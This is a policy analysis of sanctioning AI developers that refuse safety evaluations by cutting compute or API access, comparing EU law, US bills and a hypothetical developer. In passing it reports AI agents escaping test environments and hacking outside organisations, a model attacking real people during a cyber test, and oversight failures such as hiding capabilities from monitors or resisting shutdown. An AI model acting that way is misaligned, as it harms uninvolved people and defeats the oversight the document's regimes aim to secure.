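# Cutting compute or API access as a civil sanction for AI developers who refuse safety evaluations

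## What would be cut off, and for what

A government could cut off compute or API access to sanction an AI developer that refuses to let outsiders test its model for dangerous abilities. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. An API (application programming interface) lets customers' software send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. A cut-off can be compute withdrawal, which stops or limits a developer's use of data-centre capacity, or API suspension, which stops it from serving a model to customers. The policy question is whether a government should respond to a refusal this way instead of prosecuting the company. No government appears to have cut off a developer purely for declining a test. The nearest event, the US government's action against two models of the developer Anthropic in June 2026, relied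 on export controls.

The companies concerned are frontier developers, the small group that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

### What a safety evaluation involves

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards work. Some are run by government bodies and others by independent assessors. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models for cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office may test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

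*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes a test in which a model has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The testers estimate that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so a better-funded attacker might get further with it. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. Even a thorough evaluation therefore provides evidence about risk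 but cannot certify that a model is safe or unsafe.

In the United States, such testing depends on agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover testing after release. All five major American frontier developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House finalised a testing framework in August 2026 that is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. A sanction for refusal requires a law that obliges developers to submit to testing.

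### What the evaluator needs to see

How much a tester can learn depends on how much access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester retrain the model on chosen data to bring out hidden abilities. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals.

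An ordinary customer account is a poor substitute for any of these. It limits how many requests a user can send, which may leave too few results for sound statistics. Models on sale also have safeguards that make them decline dangerous requests, so a tester who gets no answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. Evaluators therefore ask for versions without safeguards, and NIST notes that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

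Documents also matter, including those that show which hazardous topics the training data included, what the company's own tests found and how its filters work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add board minutes, staff interviews and records of how the company used its compute, though they are discussing audits of whole companies, which go further than a test of one model. The time allowed for testing matters too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week.

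European law now goes further than these practices. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand access not only through an API but also to source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. It may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Yet as of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. A developer might therefore be refusing access that no competitor had ever granted.

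A developer could have honest reasons to refuse. A tester who has learned how to get past a model's safety filters knows things that would help an attacker if they leaked. A skilled analyst can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. Testers who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists theft of intellectual property, tampering with models and adversaries using them as weapons among the dangers of outside access. Charnock and colleagues think most of this is manageable. Testers can work through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, under confidentiality agreements and with one member of staff as liaison. They consider grey-box access clearly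 feasible for developers today. The security objection is stronger when a developer is asked for the weights themselves.

### An invented refusal

Suppose a frontier developer called Larkfield sells a model named Wren. Several thousand businesses use Wren through Larkfield's API, including one that makes software for hospitals. Larkfield owns no data centres. It rents chips from a large cloud company, both to run Wren and to train Wren's successor. Larkfield's programmers write much of their code with a competitor's model.

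The law requires Larkfield to let a government evaluator test its model, Wren. The evaluator asks for a version of Wren without safeguards, the records of Larkfield's internal tests, and 20 business days to do the work. Larkfield offers one week with the same API that any customer can use. Its lawyers cite the risk of leaks and the burden on staff.

This counts as a refusal, because refusal includes delaying, limiting or denying the access a required evaluation needs. But Wren has not failed an evaluation. It may be harmless, or it may be able to do what Mythos Preview did on the simulated network. Nobody outside Larkfield can tell which, and meanwhile thousands of businesses are using it.

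### From the chip to the customer

Wren is part of a long supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the upper part as it stood at the time. One Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Compute providers install the chips in data centres and rent them out or use them for their own AI divisions. The developer trains a model, keeps it on the provider's servers and opens an API. Software firms build products on the API, and their customers use those products, perhaps without knowing whose model is answering.

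A government can interrupt this chain by blocking the sale of chips, ordering the compute provider to close or shrink the developer's account, or ordering the developer to close its API. Blocking sales would do little to Larkfield in the short run because its provider has already installed the chips, so the practical options are to act on the account or the API.

The idea of enforcing AI rules by cutting off a developer's account comes from policy research on compute governance, which Sastry and colleagues set out most fully in its early years. They argued that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is physical. It is detectable because a frontier training cluster of the time held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can disconnect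 a user, whereas nobody can recall a dataset or an algorithm once copies are in circulation. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and measure their performance. The small number of firms in the supply chain strengthens all three properties.

In a case like Larkfield's, excludability matters most. The government already knows who the developer is and can find out who rents it chips, so detection adds little at first, but it becomes important if Larkfield tries to move. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which later restated the argument, points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. A foreign provider may have no obligations to the government. Sastry and colleagues also note that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running in it, unless its owner monitors customers and reports on them.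 Quantifiability makes partial measures possible, such as an order that caps Larkfield's chips but leaves its account open.

The 2024 paper mentions cutting compute as a punishment only briefly. Sastry and colleagues write that regulators could reduce the flow of compute to those they expect to break the rules, "or as a penalty for past violations". They list this alongside civil and criminal penalties and do not argue that it should replace them. The co-authors also differed considerably over which compute policies were desirable at all, and they recommended compute-based controls only for risks that justify control in advance. The physical argument shows that a government could carry out the sanction, but not whether an unanswered request for access is reason enough to do so.

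The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a different kind of scheme, in which a developer would notify a public authority before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. Such access might be limited to certified developers. This resembles a licence, because the developer has to qualify before getting the compute. Larkfield, by contrast, already has its compute, and its customers depend on what runs on it.

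### Three things a government could take away

A government could cut off the developer's compute, its API, or the models and tools it gets from other firms. The effects on Larkfield would differ considerably depending on which of these it cut off.

| What the government withdraws | Who has to act | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's compute | The cloud company | Training of Wren's successor, and Wren too if the cut is deep enough | Any copy of Wren on chips outside the order |
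| Larkfield's API | Larkfield, and any firm that resells Wren | Sales of Wren and the products built on it | Training, and Larkfield's own use of Wren |
| Larkfield's access to other firms' models and tools | Those firms | Work that depends on them, such as coding with the competitor's model | Wren, its API and the training of its successor |

The depth of a compute cut matters because training a model takes thousands of chips working together, while Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen. A popular product needs many copies at once, but a ceiling on compute could still halt work on Wren's successor while leaving the hospital software enough capacity to function. The sanction's effect is limited, however, because Larkfield could lose nearly all its chips and still run Wren privately.

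API suspension has almost the opposite effects. It protects customers from an untested model and takes away Larkfield's income, but the company keeps the model. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise even when a model is never deployed externally. A thief may steal the weights, or staff may use the model for internal tasks where it behaves in ways they did not intend. Suspension works fairly well if the government is worried about what criminals might do with Wren as paying customers, but it does little about theft or what Larkfield's next model will be able to do.

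All this assumes that Wren is a closed-weight model, which customers can reach only through an API or something similar. If Larkfield had published the weights, anyone with suitable chips could run a copy, and no order against Larkfield would recall those copies.

Cutting off a developer's access to other firms' models is the mildest of these measures. Larkfield's programmers would work more slowly or switch to Wren, and its customers might not notice. The measure would also require competitors to enforce the law against a rival. It may have some value as pressure, but it leaves the untested model on the market.

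### Sanction, prevention and prosecution

A government could suspend Larkfield's API on different legal grounds, which affect what officials must prove and when the suspension ends. A criminal penalty requires a conviction, so a prosecutor has to prove an offence to a high standard, and the punishment can fall on individual executives as well as the company. A civil sanction needs no conviction; an authority or a court imposes a fine, a suspension or the loss of a licence because the company broke a duty. A preventive order stops an activity because it is dangerous, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

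EU law separates civil penalties from preventive measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* guidance, a developer that withholds access from the AI Office faces a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The July 2026 regulation allows the Commission to act faster when it fears serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It may then keep a model off the market as an interim measure, before opening proceedings for a fine, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the AI Act.

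The appropriate route depends on what happened between the developer and the evaluator. If Larkfield had given the testers access to Wren and Wren had taken over their simulated network, the government would have evidence of danger, which is the natural basis for a preventive order. Larkfield would have done nothing wrong by submitting to the evaluation. If the testers had then told Larkfield to repair its safeguards and it had refused, the government would have both evidence of danger and a breach of duty.

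So far there is only the breach, which is easy to prove because Larkfield put its answer in writing. Danger is hard to prove because the test that might have revealed it never took place. To justify a preventive order, officials would need other evidence, such as incidents involving Wren or results from comparable models. A civil suspension requires no finding about Wren, but officials must defend switching off a hospital's software because another company withheld a test version and some records. Larkfield could end the suspension by granting access to them. If Wren then did badly in the evaluation, a preventive order might replace the suspension.

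## Which evaluations are compulsory, and what counts as refusing

As of December 2026, European Union law requires developers like Larkfield to accept evaluations. The United States has no such federal requirement, though two bills in Congress would create one.

### What Europe can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission three powers over companies that offer general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as designed to escalate. First, under Article 91, the AI Office can demand technical documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient,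 the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Finally, under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a model.

According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary of Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for these models, mishandles a request for information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or fails to give access to its model for an evaluation. It can therefore fine a developer for refusing access without showing that the model is dangerous. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because negligence is enough, a developer that loses track of the deadline can also be fined.

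These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), and the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The AI Office asked some questions about safety, security and independent evaluations, and sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

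None of this involved a developer denying access to a model. The proceedings that the Commission was planning in December against Anthropic and OpenAI don't involve denied access either. They concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. The fine for refusing access therefore appears to be untested.

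The European duty is also weakest before release, when an evaluation could do the most good. According to European Commission guidance, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could demand access to Wren now but would have to wait to demand access to its successor.

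### What American law asks for today

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal framework for testing AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes a clause under which the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A developer can therefore decline a test under the framework without breaking the law or owing a fine.

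The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for clearance before launching it broadly. The think tank reasonably infers that OpenAI feared the same treatment, though OpenAI mentioned only the request. Such pressure is harder to contest than a fine because no rule defines refusal, so a developer cannot dispute whether it refused.

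State laws mostly require documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. When they release a model, they must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but a developer that used none can report that. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois' SB 315 comes closer to compulsory evaluation because it requires annual independent audits from 2028, though these cover companies rather than individual models.

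### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), would replace much of this. It would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. The office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill went to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

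Under the bill, developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. Section 5 would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would assess whether the developer's safeguards and governance keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including for models used only internally, and would report at least every six months. A Commerce official could require an extra assessment at any time.

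The assessor would be entitled to timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. A company that denied access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which would compel access without taking anything off the market. The bill's emergency orders could suspend a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

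### The bill that bars refusers from the market

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much harsher rule. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would bar developers from deploying a model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 individual calculations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The bill applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for interstate or foreign commerce, and starting a training run is enough to be covered. There is no revenue threshold, so a small firm that heavily adapts someone else's very large open-weight model would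 seem to be covered too.

These developers would have to take part in an evaluation programme that the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days. They would also have to hand over, on request, the materials the programme needs, including the model's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its training and architecture. Unless a developer did both, it could not release the model, sell it or provide access to it outside its own custody, and publishing the weights would count as release. The penalty for violating these duties or the ban would be at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

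Under the bill, the ban depends only on whether the developer takes part in testing and supplies the materials. The department would test for loss of control, use as a weapon by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and deceptive behaviour by the model, among other things. Its testers would have to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks found, but could go on selling even if they were severe.

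This separates refusal from failure, but it means that a harmless model would leave the market if its maker withheld its training data, while a dangerous model with a cooperative maker would stay. The sponsors may have accepted this temporarily, since the programme's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend permanent oversight, including licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

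For Larkfield, the ban would work like an API suspension, in addition to the daily fine. The bill has no special rule for a model already in use when its developer stops cooperating. But an open API provides access every day, so the natural reading is that Larkfield would have to close it. The bill includes no wind-down period for the hospital software or anything else built on Wren.

S. 2938 does not define taking part, set a deadline for handing over materials or provide a procedure for objecting to a request. The only limit on the Secretary's requests is that they be necessary to carry out the programme. The bill also does not name the official who would enforce the ban or specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. That last omission is a problem for anyone who wants to use the bill as a model for a sanction without prosecution.

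| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What developers must submit to | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Requests for information; evaluation by the Commission or its experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal framework | In effect, voluntary | Nothing compulsory | No legal penalty |
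| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework, incident reports | No duty to submit a model for testing |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports | No duty to submit a model for testing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Depends on enforcement of the audit duty |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Bill in the House | Ongoing assessment by a licensed organisation, for very large developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; court injunction |
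| S. 2938 | Bill in the Senate | Federal testing programme; code, data and weights on request | At least $1 million per day; no deployment |

### Models that evaluators could not get

In the best-documented cases of withheld access, the evaluator had no legal right to the model, or at least was not using one. The longest case concerns the EU and Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and limited to a small group of mainly American organisations so that they could repair security flaws before attackers found them. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that by May the Commission had been asking for access for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model. IAPP reported that Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly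 because the invitation came at short notice.

Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. In late May it offered access to ENISA, but months of wrangling over the type and scope followed. Some of this concerned secure access on the European side, a source told Agence Europe. The American export controls came next. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July the Commission confirmed the offer had not yet led to access.

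ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. In June, CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, had complained that ENISA spent weeks petitioning a private American company, and argued that the AI Office should be able to evaluate such models in-house. Still, it is hard to call the episode a refusal in the legal sense, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August, ENISA is not the body that Article 92 empowers, and at least part of the delay was beyond Anthropic's control.

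Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, lost access it was used to having. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not help test before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic's stated reason was that only a set of American organisations could use the model. Later that month, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relayed a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

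The gap did not last long. In October a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

These cases are more complicated than a stubborn company defying a regulator. If Britain had a law like S. 2938 in September, it would have punished Anthropic for doing what the company's own government reportedly wanted. However, Anthropic could in principle have turned down a White House request, unlike the June export controls, which bound it.

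### From a flat no to an honest dispute

The clearest refusal is a written one. If the British institute had held a legal right to test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's answer that only American organisations could have the model would have counted as a written refusal.

Delay is harder to judge because some of it is legitimate. Under the European Commission's July 2026 regulation, a developer can ask for more time before the deadline passes. The Commission considers whether the request is well substantiated and whether an extension would harm the investigation. Harm to the investigation is a major concern with AI models because, as ENISA found, an evaluator who waits three months may be testing a version that the developer has already replaced. The FRONTIER Act requires "timely" access but doesn't specify a number of days, so a court might have to set one.

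A developer may also grant only partial access, as Larkfield did when it offered a customer account for one week. The European rule requires access to be free of technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The decision requesting access may set minimum speeds and capacity, so that a developer cannot claim to comply by providing a connection too slow to use. The "materially impede" standard is sensible because it depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. A cap on requests that would ruin a test needing thousands of attempts might be harmless in a quick check of a filter.

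Sometimes a developer offers full access, but on terms the evaluator cannot accept. In Europe the Commission sets the conditions of access in its decision, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the developer impose security and confidentiality rules on its assessor, as long as they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. For the lighter annual audit, the bill expressly allows developers to restrict note-taking and to require auditors to read documents on the premises. Such terms would be tolerable for a review of board minutes, but a ban on taking notes comes close to a refusal when the evaluator has to run a long series of tests on a model.

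Good-faith disputes are hard to classify. Besides fearing leaks, a developer may sincerely doubt that the evaluator is competent to handle the model, and a recent incident gives that doubt some basis. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in July 2026, during one of the British institute's own cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model was partly at fault, since it often reasoned on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. Still, a developer asked to provide a version without safeguards could reasonably want to know how the evaluator would contain it.

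European law gives developers limited ways to raise such objections. A developer can submit reasoned observations about an independent expert's independence or qualifications, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission may also drop an expert who fails to protect confidential information. But the July regulation has no matching procedure for objecting to the Commission's own testers, and no clause that suspends deadlines while an objection is pending. The FRONTIER Act reduces disputes over competence by letting the developer pick its assessor from the licensed organisations, with the obvious danger that developers will pick the most lenient one.

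A workable rule would not count a dispute as refusal if the developer raises it before the deadline, identifies the item it objects to, offers another way to answer the evaluator's question, and obeys the authority's ruling. Continued resistance after the authority has considered and rejected the objection would count as refusal, even if the objection is sincere. S. 2938 does not allow for this distinction, so an honest dispute over a single dataset could put a developer out of compliance, just as an outright refusal would.

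### What should be on file first

Losing access to the market is a heavy consequence for what may be a misunderstanding about log files, so the authority should have a written record before it declares a refusal. Most of the pieces already exist in European law or in the FRONTIER Act, though no single regime has put them together:

1. A short structured dialogue. Under Article 92 the AI Office may hold one before it requests access, to learn about a developer's internal testing and safeguards. The text, published by the European Commission, makes this optional. It should have an end date, given how the Mythos talks dragged on.
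2. A written decision that gives the legal basis and purpose, lists each component and level of access required, sets the deadline and warns of the penalty.
3. An item-by-item reply from the developer, stating what it will provide, what it will not, why, and what it offers instead. If another government stands in the way, the developer should attach the order, or state that there was only a request.
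4. A prompt ruling on any objection, preferably by someone other than the evaluator concerned.
5. A statement from the evaluator of which questions the missing access left unanswered. The FRONTIER Act requires assessors to describe any material limitation on their access in their reports, which would supply this almost automatically.
6. Preliminary findings of refusal, with the evidence and time to respond. The EU's minimum of 21 days before a fine is a reasonable floor.

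The third and fourth items go beyond what either text requires, and they matter most for telling a refusal from a dispute. Without an item-by-item reply, each side can later give its own account of what was offered. If there is no ruling on an objection, the authority that wants access also decides, in effect, whether the objection was reasonable.

The process would take Larkfield and the evaluator several weeks, during which Wren would stay on sale, untested. Larkfield would have to explain in writing why its limited offer was enough. If its real concern was leaks, it could offer the full test on its own servers. If it lost the argument and still offered nothing further, the authority could prove a refusal.

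## How an order to suspend access would work

An authority that has proved a refusal still needs a legal power to take Wren off the market. A law that grants this power has to specify what triggers an order, who issues it, whom it binds, how long it lasts, who can review it and what the penalty is for disobeying it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers these points in far more detail than S. 2938 does. Its orders are a response to danger rather than refusal, but a law against refusal could use much of the same procedure.

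### Suspension under the FRONTIER Act

Under the text the US House of Representatives received in July 2026, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a frontier model if the Secretary finds that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model providing weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

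The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, though the catastrophe may be some way off. Officials could argue that a widely sold model capable of running cyberattacks unaided already meets the test, even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. Larkfield would reply that this makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and the courts would have to decide.

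Section 8 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The duty to accept assessments applies only to the largest developers. A smaller company could therefore have its model suspended even if it was never required to accept an assessment.

Commerce can limit an order to particular customers, purposes or channels of access, or to the time a specified safeguard is missing. For example, it could close Wren's API to new accounts and leave the hospital software running. An order can also go further than an API suspension and stop Larkfield's own staff from using Wren or training it further. Unless Commerce provides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of Wren and any later model trained in substantial part on Wren's outputs, so Larkfield could not avoid it by adjusting the model slightly and selling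 it under another name.

Each order must describe the conduct or circumstances that create the risk, the restrictions, a timetable for compliance and the criteria for lifting the order. If Larkfield could remove the risk by fixing something, the order must describe the fix. The timetable could include a wind-down period, but the bill does not require one.

The Commerce Department must start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the department must give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent to allow the delay. A final order requires a full written finding that states its factual basis. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must also apply them in a technical assessment.

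Suppose the bill is law and Commerce has evidence that Wren can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. The dates in this timeline are invented, but the limits come from the bill.

| Date | What happens | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2027 | Commerce notifies Larkfield and invites it to respond or fix the problem | No minimum period |
| 1 March | Commerce serves a provisional order and Larkfield closes the API | Takes effect on service |
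| 4 March | Last day for Commerce to send the order to Congress | 3 days after issue |
| 11 March | Last day for Larkfield to request an expedited hearing, which it does | 10 days after service |
| 10 April | Last day for Commerce to hold the hearing and decide | 30 days after receiving the request |
| 12 April | Commerce issues a final order | Only while the provisional order is in force, so by 15 April at the latest |
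| 13 April | Larkfield sues in the federal district court in Washington | Not before a final order |
| 23 April | Last day for the court to set a schedule | 10 days after filing |
| 11 July | The final order lapses unless Commerce renews it | 90 days after issue |
| 9 October | The first renewal lapses | Up to 90 days, with a new finding each time |

Larkfield could end the provisional order sooner by requesting a hearing promptly. The order lapses 45 days after service or 7 days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If Larkfield requested its hearing on 1 March, Commerce would have to decide by 31 March, and the provisional order would end by 7 April unless a final order had replaced it. If Larkfield missed the deadline for requesting a hearing, Commerce could issue a final order straight after the tenth day.

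At the hearing, Commerce must show Larkfield all the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This protects Larkfield, but the Secretary who issued the order also appoints the hearing officer and makes the decision. In the timeline, the API stays shut for six weeks before Larkfield can challenge the order in court, although it can argue sooner that the law itself is unconstitutional. If Commerce lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court reviews whether the evidence justified it. The department could not immediately repeat the order, however, because a second one needs materially different facts.

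Once the case reaches court, the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is a fairly deferential test. Larkfield can also apply to Commerce at any time to lift the order, and Commerce must answer within 14 days. Commerce must lift the order when Larkfield meets the stated criteria or the imminent risk has passed.

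Each violation of an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, with each day counted separately, and a wilful violation is also a crime. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction without showing the irreparable harm that courts normally require.

### The missing link to refusal

A developer that refuses an assessment faces only fines and an injunction for the refusal. Suspension requires a separate finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed assessor that discovers such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but an assessor that Larkfield has shut out is unlikely to discover it.

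A provisional order does not require a technical assessment, so Commerce could try to rely on other evidence. It might cite the abilities of comparable models and treat Larkfield's silence as a reason for concern. At the hearing, it would have to defend this as adequate evidence about Wren. If it succeeded, it could make a completed evaluation one of the criteria for lifting the order. Refusal could therefore prolong a suspension, but only one that began for other reasons.

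Section 8 might also complicate a separate sanction. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the section would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An order based only on refusal would fall outside this rule. But if officials defended the order by arguing that an untested Wren might cause a catastrophe at any moment, Larkfield could claim that they were using the wrong procedure. Congress would do better to create an explicit second ground for suspension and state how it relates to the first.

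Others have also noticed that the government would learn about more problems than it could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting a safety incident require no harm at all, while the government could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to "act upstream", before a catastrophe is imminent. It wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards. This differs from a sanction for refusing an evaluation, because an assessor needs access before it can identify a gap.

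A refusal-based order could keep section 8's written reasons, narrow scope, expiry dates and rescission criteria. It would not need the provisional stage, because the authority would already have spent weeks establishing the refusal and could hold the hearing before any suspension. To renew the order every 90 days, Commerce would have to show only that Larkfield was still withholding access it had been told to give, which is much easier to prove than continuing danger.

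### Waiting for an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could order a company to use these controls. The bill covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

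Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Others require no damage, such as a system hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or a system pursuing goals that its developer and operator did not intend. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), described a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower because a system's capability alone does not justify an order.

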